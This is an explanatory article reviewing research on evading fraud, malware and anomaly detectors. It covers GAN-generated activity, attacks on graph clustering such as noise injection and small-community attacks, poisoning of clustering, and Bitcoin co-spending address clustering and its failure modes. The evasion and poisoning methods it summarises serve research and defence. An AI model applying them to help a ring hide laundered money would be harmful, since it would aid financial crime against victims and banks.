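# Generative adversarial networks against fraud and anomaly detectors based on clustering and graph heuristics

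## Fraud detectors, generative adversarial networks and evasion

A fraud detector flags financial activity as suspicious, usually so that a person can investigate it. Banks use detectors on payments, exchanges on trades, auditors on accounting entries, and blockchain investigators on the public ledgers of cryptocurrencies. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one of which learns to produce artificial data that resemble real data. Researchers have begun to train GANs to produce financial activity that a detector will not flag, partly to find out what a criminal could do and partly to build better detectors.

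Existing detectors probably miss most fraud, though nobody knows exactly how much. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that money laundering amounts to 2.1–4% of the world economy. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that puts the success rate of efforts against laundering as low as 0.2%.

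### A chain of mule accounts and the detectors that look for it

Suppose a thief tricks a company into paying a false invoice. The money goes to the accounts of ten people, who each keep a little and send the rest to three further accounts, and from there it leaves the country. The ten people are money mules. Europol's *Money Muling* defines a mule as a person who passes on money received from a third party in return for a commission, and the European Banking Federation notes that mules often don't know they are working for criminals. Moving money through many accounts to hide its source is called layering. SECP, Pakistan's securities regulator, lists it as the middle stage of laundering, between placement (getting the proceeds into the financial system) and integration (returning them to the economy so that they look legitimate).

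The simplest detector is a set of alert rules, which are if-then tests written by experts. One rule might flag an account whose behaviour changes suddenly, and another might flag money that comes in and goes straight out again. The mule accounts would probably trigger both. Östman and colleagues report that most monitoring in practice is rule-based. Rules are easy to read, but plenty of honest people also receive money and pass it on the next day, and according to Jensen and Iosifidis more than 98% of money laundering alarms can be false. Rules are also easy to guess, and people were evading them long before machine learning. For example, banks in the United States must report every cash transaction above a sum fixed in law, so some launderers split large amounts into smaller ones.

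A second approach gives each account an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it looks. The score often comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct common patterns, so a large reconstruction error marks an unusual case. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 819,990 Brazilian export firms in which Paula and colleagues compressed 18 numbers per firm to three and used the error to pick out 20 high-risk firms. A mule account that had only ever received a wage and paid for groceries would score high in the week of the theft, but so would the account of somebody who had just sold a house.

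Clustering reduces this problem by comparing accounts with similar ones, which it groups without any labelled examples of fraud. The k-means method, for instance, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each account to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its accounts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Among the cases that Jensen and Iosifidis review, Alexandre and Balsa sorted about 2.4 million clients of a financial institution into seven clusters and designated two as risky. Larik and Haider instead scored each incoming transaction by how its size and frequency compared with those in the client's own cluster. A payment that would be routine for a small business then stands out in a student's account. Without labels, though, it is hard to check how well such a detector works.

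The ten mule accounts may not look very odd individually, but together they form a suspicious pattern in which one account pays ten, and the ten pay three. Graph methods treat accounts as points and payments as links between them, and look for such patterns or for unusual positions in the network. Some group accounts by who pays whom, which is a form of clustering. Others use a graph neural network (GNN), which scores an account from its own features and those of its neighbours. Östman and colleagues point out that fan-out (one account paying many) and fan-in (many paying one) occur in both honest and criminal activity. An employer paying salaries, for example, produces a fan-out, so these patterns are ambiguous evidence. Each bank also sees only the transactions in its own books, so if the ten mules use six banks, no single bank sees the whole pattern.

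The last kind is the supervised classifier, which learns from past cases labelled as fraudulent or honest. It estimates the probability $F(x)$ that an account with features $x$ deserves a report, and raises an alert if $F(x)$ reaches a cut-off. The features can come from any of the other methods. In another study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, Colladon and Remondi built three graphs from 33,670 transactions of an Italian factoring firm, computed each client's position in them, and used the results to train a classifier on 288 clients, labelled by whether they had a connection to a laundering trial. Labels of that quality are rare. A bank's suspicious activity reports mostly record unconfirmed suspicion, and the authorities seldom tell the bank what came of them, so a classifier trained on these reports learns, in effect, what earlier investigators found suspicious.

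### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

Most of the evidence in this field compares a detector's score before and after an attack, so the choice of score matters. Accuracy can be misleading when fraud is rare. If 100 of 100,000 accounts are mules, a detector that never raises an alert is right about 99,900 accounts, an accuracy of 99.9%. A detector that flags 1,000 accounts and catches 80 of the mules has a lower accuracy, 99.06%, because it is wrong about 920 honest accounts and 20 mules.

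Three other numbers describe the second detector more usefully.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of alerts that are right | 80 of 1,000, or 8% |
| Recall | share of fraud that the detector catches | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Alert rate | share of all cases that it flags | 1,000 of 100,000, or 1% |

If half of the 80 mules the detector caught change their behaviour and evade detection, recall drops from 80% to 40% and precision from 8% to about 4%. Accuracy only falls from 99.06% to 99.02%, so reporting accuracy alone would hide a very successful attack.

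All of these numbers depend on the cut-off. Lowering it catches more fraud but usually reduces precision, so researchers often plot precision against recall at every possible cut-off and report the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. A perfect detector scores 1. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random detector scores the share of positive cases in the data, which here is 0.001. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore 300 times better than chance. The more familiar ROC curve plots recall against the share of honest cases wrongly flagged, and its area is 0.5 for a random detector however rare fraud is. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that this makes the ROC curve easy to misread on unbalanced data, as in this example, where the detector flags fewer than 1 in 100 honest accounts but 92% of its alerts are wrong.

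Comparisons between studies can also mislead because precision depends on how common fraud is in the test data. The same detector would have a precision of about 91% instead of 8% on a sample in which one account in ten was a mule. Experimenters often raise the share of fraud in their test data because real fraud is so scarce.

### What the two networks in a GAN learn

The generator $G$ takes random numbers $z$ and turns them into a sample $G(z)$, say a week of payments among a handful of accounts. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample, which may come from real records or from the generator, and outputs a number between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the sample is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea in 2014 with this objective:

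$$\min_G \max_D \; \big( R(D) + S(D,G) \big)$$

The first term, $R(D)$, is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real samples $x$, and it is highest when the discriminator scores them near 1. The second, $S(D,G)$, is the average of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ over generated samples, and it is highest when the discriminator scores them near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the sum and adjusting the generator to lower the second term, since the generator does not affect the first. The generator lowers the second term by producing samples that the discriminator scores as real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem, because each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot change.

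For any given generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, the real data's share of the total density at $x$. Substituting this into the objective gives $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,|\,p_g)-\log 4$, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only if they are the same. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the distribution of the real data, and at that point the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything. Actual training often falls short of this. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cai, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of uses in privacy and security, lists among the known problems unstable training and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample.

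In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator estimates whether data are real, whereas a bank's fraud detector estimates whether activity is suspicious. A thief's chain of payments is real, since it is in the bank's own records, but highly suspicious. A discriminator may easily identify a generated week of payments as artificial because people get their wages on a public holiday, even though the payments trigger no alert rule. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, which is slightly confusing for fraud because the bank's detector already acts as the police.

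An ordinary GAN trained on a bank's unlabelled records learns the mixture it is given, in which 999 accounts in 1,000 are honest. Most of its output would pass the detector but be useless to a criminal, because ordinary payments do not move stolen money. To imitate a launderer, a generator must also be trained towards the launderer's goal, and perhaps penalised for setting off alerts. *The GANfather* (Pereira, Bono and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, adds terms of this kind to the generator's training. These terms move the generated data away from the real data, so the discriminator need not end up guessing. It may learn to separate the two very well, and a bank can then use it as a new detector, though it will have learned to recognise the generator's simulated laundering, which may differ from real laundering.

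Realism can also be a poor standard for judging generated samples. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* that a sample may look realistic but be functionally impossible, or look imperfect overall and still expose a weakness in a detector. In payments, for example, an account can't send money it never had.

Fraudsters and defenders can both use GANs. Cai and colleagues describe designs in which the generator attacks and the discriminator defends, and others in which these roles are reversed. In fraud detection, the most common defensive use is to make extra examples of fraud, so that a classifier has more than a few dozen to learn from. Another, a form of adversarial training, is to generate activity that might evade a detector and then train the detector on whatever gets through. A criminal could use the same generator to evade detection.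 Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed 289 publications since January 2021 on GANs in cybersecurity defence, a wider field that includes fraud. They classed 45.3% as offline proofs of concept and found none that demonstrated sustained validation in operation.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, divides attacks by when they happen. Evasion happens once the detector is in use. The attacker changes their own activity so that the detector does not flag it, as when the thief's mules spread out their payments to look like household spending. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the data from which the detector learns. For example, the mules might spend a year making odd but harmless transfers so that the next version of the detector learns to treat such transfers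 as normal. The distinction is less clear with clustering, because a bank that regroups its accounts every month learns from the same activity it is judging, and a ring that changes its own payments also changes the groups.

The second division is by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the detector's inner workings, including its training data and design. Few criminals know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the detector's workings and can at most submit cases and see the results. Grey-box attackers have varying degrees of partial knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues mention finance as a field where it matters whether the attacker knows the features, which are the quantities the detector computes from raw transactions before scoring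 them. For example, someone who knows that a bank measures how long money stays in an account knows a good deal about its detector, even without seeing the model.

An attacker who can't see the detector can build a surrogate, a model that behaves like it. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes how to do this with limited knowledge, though its version is fairly generous, since the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects substitute data and trains a surrogate on them. Where possible, the labels should come from the target's own decisions, so that the surrogate copies its mistakes as well. The attacker then looks for changes that lower the surrogate's score while staying within a set distance of the original sample, and tries the result on the real target. Attacks often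 carry over from one model to another, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues that traces this to two main factors, the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

How much of this works against a bank depends on the feedback the attacker gets. Recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A researcher can easily run that many against a model on a computer, but each of a launderer's queries is a real payment through an account that the bank may close. A card thief learns at once whether a purchase went through, while a launderer may learn nothing, because banks are not allowed to disclose information about laundering alarms. An account that still works a week later may already be in a report to the authorities.

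## How clustering and graph methods find fraud rings, and how a ring can change its own cluster

A fraud ring is a group of accounts used together for fraud, such as the mule accounts that pass on the money from a false invoice. Graph methods look for rings in a network whose nodes are accounts and whose links are the dealings between them. They output groups of accounts, and an investigator or a classifier then decides which groups deserve attention. A ring escapes detection if its accounts end up in a group that looks ordinary, and it has some control over the grouping because its own payments are part of the network.

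### From a list of payments to a list of groups

Community detection divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Simply cutting as few links as possible does not work, because the fewest cuts come from putting every account in the same group. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, instead compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would produce. Let $A_{ij}$ be the number of links between accounts $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ the number of links that account $i$ has, and $m$ the number of links in the whole network. If links fell at random but each account kept its total, $i$ and $j$ would share $k_ik_j/2m$ links on average. For a division into two groups, with $s_i=1$ for accounts in one group and $s_i=-1$ for accounts in the other, the modularity is

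$$Q=\frac{1}{4m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)s_is_j$$

The total adds the surplus over chance for each pair of accounts in the same group and subtracts it for each pair in different groups. For any number of groups, the same quantity is the sum of $L_c/m-(d_c/2m)^2$ over all groups $c$, where $L_c$ is the number of links inside the group and $d_c$ is the sum of its accounts' link counts, so a link inside the group counts twice.

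Finding the division with the highest $Q$ is probably intractable for large networks, so practical methods approximate it. Newman computes the leading eigenvector of the matrix whose entries are the terms in brackets, splits the accounts by the sign of their entries in that eigenvector, and repeats this within each part until no split raises $Q$. On the friendships in a US karate club in the 1970s, this recovered exactly the two factions into which the club later split. The Louvain algorithm, which can handle hundreds of millions of nodes, starts with every account in its own group and merges groups as long as $Q$ rises. Both methods give each account a group label, which can be misleading even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected,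 so an investigator could receive a "ring" in which no chain of payments within the group links some members to the others. The paper's Leiden algorithm guarantees connected communities.

Spectral clustering gives each account a position in space and then runs k-means on the positions. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the steps. The input is a table $W$ of link weights, for example the number of payments between each pair of accounts. Adding up each account's weights gives its degree, and subtracting $W$ from the diagonal matrix $D$ of degrees gives the graph Laplacian, $L=D-W$. If every account $i$ gets a number $f_i$, then

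$$f^{T}Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{ij}w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

which is small when linked accounts have similar numbers. The $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are $k$ good ways of assigning such numbers, and together they give each account $k$ coordinates. If the network consists of several unconnected pieces, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each piece. The analyst has to choose $k$, often by plotting the eigenvalues and stopping where the curve flattens out.

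A node embedding also gives each account a position, but a model learns it by prediction. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, adapted a technique from language processing that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Networks have no word order, so node2vec takes many random walks along the links, starting from every node, and treats each walk as a sentence. It then looks for the vectors $f(u)$ that maximise

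$$\sum_{u}\log \Pr\big(N(u)\mid f(u)\big)$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of nodes that turn up near $u$ in the walks. Two settings determine whether a walk stays close to its starting point or wanders off. The output is a list of numbers for each account, which the analyst can pass to a clustering method or a classifier.

These methods rely on two assumptions. The first, homophily, is that linked nodes are alike, so an account with many links to known mules is probably a mule. Community detection and spectral clustering depend heavily on it. The second, structural equivalence, is that nodes in similar positions are alike even when they are far apart. For example, two mules in unconnected rings may each receive money from one account and send it on to three. Grover and Leskovec designed node2vec to capture a mixture of the two. A ring can undermine homophily by transacting with honest accounts,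 and structural equivalence by changing the pattern of payments around each member.

### Features that depend on everybody else

How long money stays in an account is a local feature, because the bank can compute it from that account's records alone, whereas the account's cluster is a global feature, because it depends on the whole graph. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction and argues that it changes what an attacker has to know. A mule can work out in advance how an action will change a local feature. Working out a cluster requires the other accounts' links, and a mule sees only their own. The expected number of links in the modularity formula, $k_ik_j/2m$, also depends on $m$, the number of links in the entire network.

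The usual methods of attack are also hard to apply to graphs, because a link either exists or doesn't, while an attack on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) add in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* that people can see whether an image has changed, but it is unclear what counts as an unnoticeable change to a graph.

Attackers can still influence global features, though, because their own links are among the inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a borrower who disguises themselves from a credit model by adding a friendship link. The attacker can move the result in their favour but may be unable to check how far it has moved.

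### Six accounts and thirty extra links

Suppose six accounts have all dealt with one another and with nobody else. (A real ring would have at least a few outside links, since the stolen money has to come from somewhere.) The accounts share 15 links, and all 30 ends of those links are inside the group. Each account then adds five links to ordinary accounts, 30 in total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
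| Links inside the group | 15 | 15 |
| Links to other accounts | 0 | 30 |
| Link ends of the group | 30 | 60 |
| Conductance | 0 | 0.5 |

Conductance is the number of links that leave a group divided by the number of link ends in the group, or in the rest of the network if that number is smaller. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also calls it the Cheeger cut. A ring that is completely separate has a conductance of 0, but it can raise this to 0.5 by adding links to the rest of the network, even though every suspicious link is still there.

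The change affects all three methods. Before it, the six accounts were a separate piece of the network and had their own zero eigenvalue in spectral clustering. Let $f$ be 1 for each of the six accounts and 0 for every other account. Then $f^{T}Lf$ is the number of links leaving the group, and dividing it by the group's number of link ends gives the conductance, which is no longer zero. A detector that keeps only the $k$ smallest eigenvalues will therefore tend to lose the group if the network contains $k$ better-separated ones. In node2vec, a simple random walk that started in the group used to stay there forever. It now leaves with probability one half at each step, so only one walk in eight stays inside for three steps, and the learned vectors mix the six accounts with their new contacts.

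By contrast, the group's own contribution to modularity, $Q$, hardly changes, because in a network of 100,000 links chance would put far fewer than one link inside such a small group, both before and after it adds the new contacts. But merging the group with a neighbouring community may raise $Q$. If one of the new contacts belongs to a community with 1,000 link ends, the number of links expected by chance between that community and the six accounts is $60\times1{,}000/200{,}000=0.3$. A single real link exceeds this, so the merger raises $Q$. An investigator then receives a large, mostly honest community that includes the six bad accounts. The same can happen to the original group as soon as it has one outside link. This effect, called the resolution limit of modularity, means that small rings can be absorbed into larger communities without any disguise.

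An analyst who counted links inside small groups would still find all 15, so some detectors score a group's density instead of its separation.

### Two attacks on a malware detector

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of weakness on Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that finds infected computers. Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until it reaches one that its operator has registered, so infected machines look up many of the same non-existent names. Pleiades builds a graph linking machines to the non-existent names they looked up, clusters the names that the same machines looked up, and passes each cluster to a classifier that identifies malware families from the characters in the names. Shared names connect infected machines much as shared payees connect mule accounts.

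The researchers rebuilt Pleiades and ran it on 12 days of traffic from a large telecommunications company, which averaged 262,000 machines and 1.8 million failed names a day. Pleiades produced 267 clusters from four known malware families, and the classifier mislabeled only one.

Two attacks designed by hand, without a GAN or any other learned attacker, change which domain names are clustered together. In targeted noise injection, infected machines look up harmless-looking names in the same pattern as the malicious ones. The two sets of names then have identical links, so the clustering puts them together, and the classifier receives a mixture that matches no malware family. In the small community attack, infected machines share fewer names, so their group becomes too small or too loosely connected for the embedding to represent. The names then scatter or fall into a cluster of tens of thousands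 of unrelated names, which practitioners call the "death star".

Chen and colleagues compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with minimal knowledge has data only from their own infected machines and from public sources. An attacker with moderate knowledge also has data from a comparable network, in this case a US university's. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the defender's whole graph. At every level, the attacker knows the detector's features, algorithms and settings, and can test clusters on the classifier or on a surrogate. "Minimal" therefore describes only the attacker's data, and even this attacker knows more about the detector than most fraudsters know about a bank's system.

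Noise injection worked at all three levels of attacker knowledge. With spectral clustering, the classifier mislabelled every cluster. An attacker with minimal knowledge made 84% of the new clusters so noisy that the classifier gave the true family a probability of zero, and more knowledge hardly helped. The same attacker cut the share of correctly labelled clusters from 80% to 2% with community detection in place of spectral clustering, and from 89% to 0.8% with node2vec.

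The evidence for the small community attack is narrower because it comes from one group of 10 infected machines and 618 names. An attacker who can't see the defender's graph has to guess how many names and links to give up. About 75% of the possible choices evaded spectral clustering and about 71% evaded node2vec, so those are the chances that a random guess succeeds for this group. They would probably be different for another group. An attacker with perfect knowledge could always find a choice that worked. The attack succeeded more often in larger networks, where a small group is harder to represent. Community detection resisted it much better because it keeps even tiny groups separate, so the attacker would have had to break the group up almost completely.

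Both attacks have drawbacks for the attacker. Extra lookups make a machine more conspicuous, which Chen and colleagues call the anomaly cost. This cost was low because about 91% of the infected machines were already at or above the 95th percentile for failed lookups, and the extra lookups barely moved them. The rest rose from the 70th percentile to the 89th on average. Simply flagging the top 5% would be a difficult defense, because in this network it would mean investigating about 13,000 machines a day. The small community attack has what the researchers call an agility cost, because an operator whose machines share fewer names has fewer alternatives when some names stop working. They measure it as the fall in the group's density, the share of possible links that exist. With the original settings, the attack could succeed without lowering the density.

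The researchers tried a different defence against each attack, and countered noise injection by retraining the classifier on clusters that contained noise. The share of correctly labelled clusters rose from 2% to 98% for community detection and from 0.8% to 98% for node2vec. They report that simple defences left only 0.2% of clusters too noisy to use. The retrained classifier also raised more false alarms in most cases. For one malware family, the false positive rate rose from 0.32% to 1.64%, which would be a serious increase for a bank where almost every account is honest. Retraining covers only the kinds of noise that the defender has already seen.

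To defend against the small community attack, the researchers changed the settings of the embedding. The usual method of plotting the eigenvalues had suggested keeping 35 of them, but choosing the number by how often the attack succeeded led to 200. They report that better settings cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%. To be sure of joining the death star, the attacker now had to reduce the group's density from 0.48 to 0.10, losing 79% of the shared lookups. This seems the more durable of the two defences, because it makes small groups visible whatever the attacker does to the names.

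The results may not fully apply to payments. A failed lookup does malware almost no harm, but a payment moves money, and a ring still has to get the stolen money to its destination. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that in other settings the attacker may be unable to remove some links and may find others hard to add.

### Merging clusters with a few added points

Earlier research on attacking clustering algorithms dealt with points in space. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, distinguish poisoning, which spoils the clustering as a whole, from obfuscation, which hides particular items in an existing cluster without disturbing the rest. They tested both on single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, so one well-placed point between two clusters can join them.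 In a set of handwritten digits, an attacker who controlled 0.2% of the data could break three clean clusters into 100 fragments, the maximum the experiment allowed. Random points had no effect because each formed a new cluster.

The obfuscation test is closer to what a fraud ring wants. The researchers gradually changed 100 images of the digit 3 until the algorithm placed them with the 6s, and many still looked like 3s. Larger changes made the attack less effective, because the altered images moved so close to the 6s that they no longer linked the other 3s to them. The attacker in these experiments knew everything about the data and the algorithm. The researchers also suspect that methods based on averages, such as k-means, would resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation.

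Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, repeated the bridge attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. This time, the attacker faced a realistic constraint and had to use working malware, to which they could only add actions. Adding 2% more samples cut the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster. The attack did less damage on a newer collection, where the bridges often landed too far from the clusters they were meant to join. The researchers think this may be because the data had fewer features for the attacker to change, which suggests that a small set of features may be safer.

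In both papers, the algorithm reclusters all the points after the attacker adds new ones, as a bank does when it regroups its accounts every month.

### A GAN against deep clustering

Deep clustering uses a neural network to assign items to clusters, and the network usually stays fixed after training. An attacker can then evade it without changing the clusters themselves. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, did this with an actual GAN. Their generator takes an image and produces a small change to it. The discriminator compares changed images with originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. The generator also has a goal of its own. If $C(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives for each cluster, the generator tries to maximise the average of

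$$\lVert C(x)-C(x+G(x))\rVert$$

subject to a penalty if the change $G(x)$ is too large. In other words, it learns to move each image as far as possible from its original cluster. It does not need to know how the model works, only what probabilities come out.

Chhabra and colleagues measured the damage with normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the clusters match the true classes and 0 when they are unrelated. On one set of images, the best model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.14, and most of the altered images ended up in a few large clusters. They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photos by person and returns only the groups, without probabilities. They trained a surrogate model, ran the GAN against it, and submitted the resulting photos to Face++. Its score fell from about 0.97 to 0.62 on 280 photos of 28 people.

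Neither defence tested worked well. A model trained to resist altered images still dropped from 0.78 to 0.25, and an anomaly detector caught between 12% and 19% of the altered images, depending on the dataset.

The attack would be hard to repeat against a bank. Chhabra and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's dataset. Training the generator also took more than 2,000 queries, each with a batch of 256 images, or at least half a million images. They call this minimal, which may be true for an online image service, but a launderer would need half a million test accounts or a surrogate model trained on records similar to the bank's. The amounts in an altered payment history must also reconcile, a constraint that doesn't apply to altered images.

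More recent work has focused on theory and on poisoning. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) models an attack as one optimisation problem nested inside another. It studies why small changes in the data can alter the result of convex clustering, which finds groups by solving a single convex optimisation problem. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) targets models that learn by placing altered copies of the same item close together. The attack exploits this process to plant a hidden weakness during training, which lets the attacker manipulate the clusters later. Ordinary data still fall into their usual clusters, so a defender who tested the model only on clean records would probably notice nothing wrong.

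## Grouping Bitcoin addresses by co-spending, and when the grouping is wrong

Blockchain investigators also group accounts, but their main rule is much simpler than modularity or a node embedding. Bitcoin records every payment in a public ledger, the blockchain, which lists addresses instead of names. An address is roughly an account number, and anyone can create as many as they like. One person may use hundreds of them, so an investigator tracing payments has to work out which addresses have the same owner.

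### How a payment links addresses

A Bitcoin payment uses up whole amounts that the payer received earlier (the inputs) and creates new amounts at other addresses (the outputs), rather than subtracting a sum from a balance. Suppose Anna received 0.3 bitcoin at address A and 0.4 at address B, and wants to pay a shop 0.5. Neither amount is enough, so her wallet software uses both as inputs. It sends 0.5 to the shop and her change, the remaining 0.2 less a fee, to a new address C that she also controls. The ledger shows two inputs and two outputs but doesn't mark which output is the change.

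The co-spending heuristic is the rule that addresses used as inputs to the same transaction belong to one owner. Each input must be signed with its address's private key, and people seldom share keys. The algorithm starts with every address in its own cluster and then goes through the ledger. Anna's payment to the shop has A and B as inputs, so the algorithm merges them. If she later pays for a bicycle from A and C, then C joins the cluster, even though B and C never appear as inputs together. The second payment also shows that C received the change from the first.

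These clusters can only grow. Investigators then look for a tag, which is outside information about who controls an address. An exchange might publish one of its addresses, or an undercover officer might buy something and note where the money went. A tag on one address applies to its whole cluster, so a single tag can identify the owner of hundreds of thousands of addresses (Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2019).

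### Why such a simple rule works

The usual evidence for the heuristic comes from Jonas Nick's 2015 master's thesis. Nick obtained the addresses of 37,585 wallets by exploiting a flaw in a lightweight wallet program that revealed which addresses were in the same wallet. Co-spending alone linked an average of 69.34% of a wallet's addresses. This figure measures recall, not how many false links the heuristic adds. The data also come from users of one kind of software, a decade ago.

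Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, used Bitcoin's first seven years of transactions to study why the rule works so well. (Fretter worked at Elliptic, which sells blockchain analysis.) It works largely because people reuse addresses, and an address that appears in several transactions links them all. Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, advised using a new address for every transaction. If everybody did this, there would be about as many new addresses as outputs, but Harrigan and Fretter found far fewer. Wallets also combined addresses more often than they needed to.

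Large services make the rule even more useful. Harrigan and Fretter found 1,955 clusters with between a thousand and ten million addresses each. These contained 16% of all addresses but created 23% of all outputs and spent 18% of all inputs. They included most of the big exchanges, gambling sites and darknet markets, so an investigator who can identify these services knows at least one party to a considerable share of all transactions. Some services avoid being grouped this way. The exchange Coinbase, for example, did not form a single cluster covering all its dealings with customers.

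Clusters also tend to grow slowly. The typical merge adds a single address to a larger cluster, and in the 30 million transactions before the study, even the 99th percentile of the increase was one address. Results are therefore fairly stable from month to month, and a merge of two large clusters is unusual enough to be a warning sign.

### What one wrong merge does

The heuristic assumes that one person usually signs for all of a transaction's inputs. The Bitcoin protocol requires a valid signature for every input, but it doesn't require the same person to make all of them.

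The assumption can fail by accident. Mt. Gox, an early exchange, for a time let customers import their private keys. The exchange could then sign for addresses that customers had been using themselves, and spend from them together with its own. Co-spending analysis therefore grouped the exchange's addresses with other people's in a cluster of more than ten million. Harrigan and Fretter found that, of the 0.01% of transactions that caused the largest jumps in cluster size while Mt. Gox was operating, most spent money from this cluster.

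CoinJoin transactions are designed to break the assumption that one user controls all of a transaction's inputs. Several independent users combine their payments into one transaction, and each signs only for their own inputs. Many do this for privacy, since anyone can read the ledger.

Suppose five unrelated users have 20 addresses each, and the heuristic has grouped each user's addresses correctly. If they then make a joint transaction with at least one input from each user, the heuristic merges the five clusters into one cluster of 100 addresses, which contains $100\times99/2=4{,}950$ pairs. Each user's own addresses make up $20\times19/2=190$ pairs, or 950 for the five users, so the share of grouped pairs that have the same owner falls from 100% to 19%.

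The false cluster can keep growing, because any address that one of the five users later spends together with an old one joins all 100 in the cluster. If it merges with a second cluster of the same kind, the result has 200 addresses and 19,900 pairs, of which 1,900 are right, or under 10%. If investigators learn that one of the ten users bought drugs online, the label will also cover the other nine. Every true link is still in place, so a recall test like Nick's would show no error.

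Grouping by co-spending merges two clusters if a single transaction spends from both, however much other evidence suggests that they are separate. This is an extreme form of the weakness that Biggio and colleagues exploited in single-linkage clustering, where one well-placed point can join two clusters. Community detection at least weighs the links between two groups against the number expected by chance.

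Fröwis and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They built co-spending clusters from all transactions up to April 2018, without any safeguard, and searched them for CoinJoins with a published detection rule. Roughly 2% of the clusters (723,247 of about 40 million) contained at least one CoinJoin, and each of these had on average about 17 addresses involved in CoinJoins. Larger clusters, which are more likely to interest an investigator, were more affected. The count predates the wider use of wallets with built-in CoinJoin, which Fröwis and colleagues expected to cause more false merges.

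### Guessing which output is the change

Co-spending misses any address that its owner never spends from together with another. Anna's address C would stay on its own if she always spent from it separately. Investigators can often recover such links by working out which output of a payment is the change and adding that address to the payer's cluster. The ledger doesn't identify the change, so they need further heuristics to find it.

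Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured how accurate these heuristics are. They looked for payments like Anna's, in which later co-spending reveals the change. After filtering, they had 35.26 million transactions with two outputs, one known to be the change and the other presumably the payment. They tested 26 heuristics on these transactions, and the table shows five. The true positive rate is the share of transactions in which a heuristic picked the change correctly, and the false positive rate is the share in which it picked the payment by mistake. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the heuristic's answers that were wrong.

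| Heuristic | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The less round amount is the change (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| An output smaller than every input is the change | 30.6% | 2.6% | 8% |
| The change has the same type of address as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% | 12% |
| The transaction that later spends the change has the same time-lock setting | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The transaction that later spends the change has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31% |

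Most of the heuristics are fairly precise but produce no result for most transactions. Rules based on the amounts and addresses in the payment became less useful over the years, probably because round amounts became rarer. Rules that compare the settings of successive transactions produced more correct results as Bitcoin gained features, but they also produced more errors from late 2017, when wallets were switching to a new transaction format.

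Combining the heuristics works much better. Möser and Narayanan trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, it identified the change in 82% of transactions, compared with 39% for a simple vote among the heuristics. It also did well on ransom payments that other researchers had traced.

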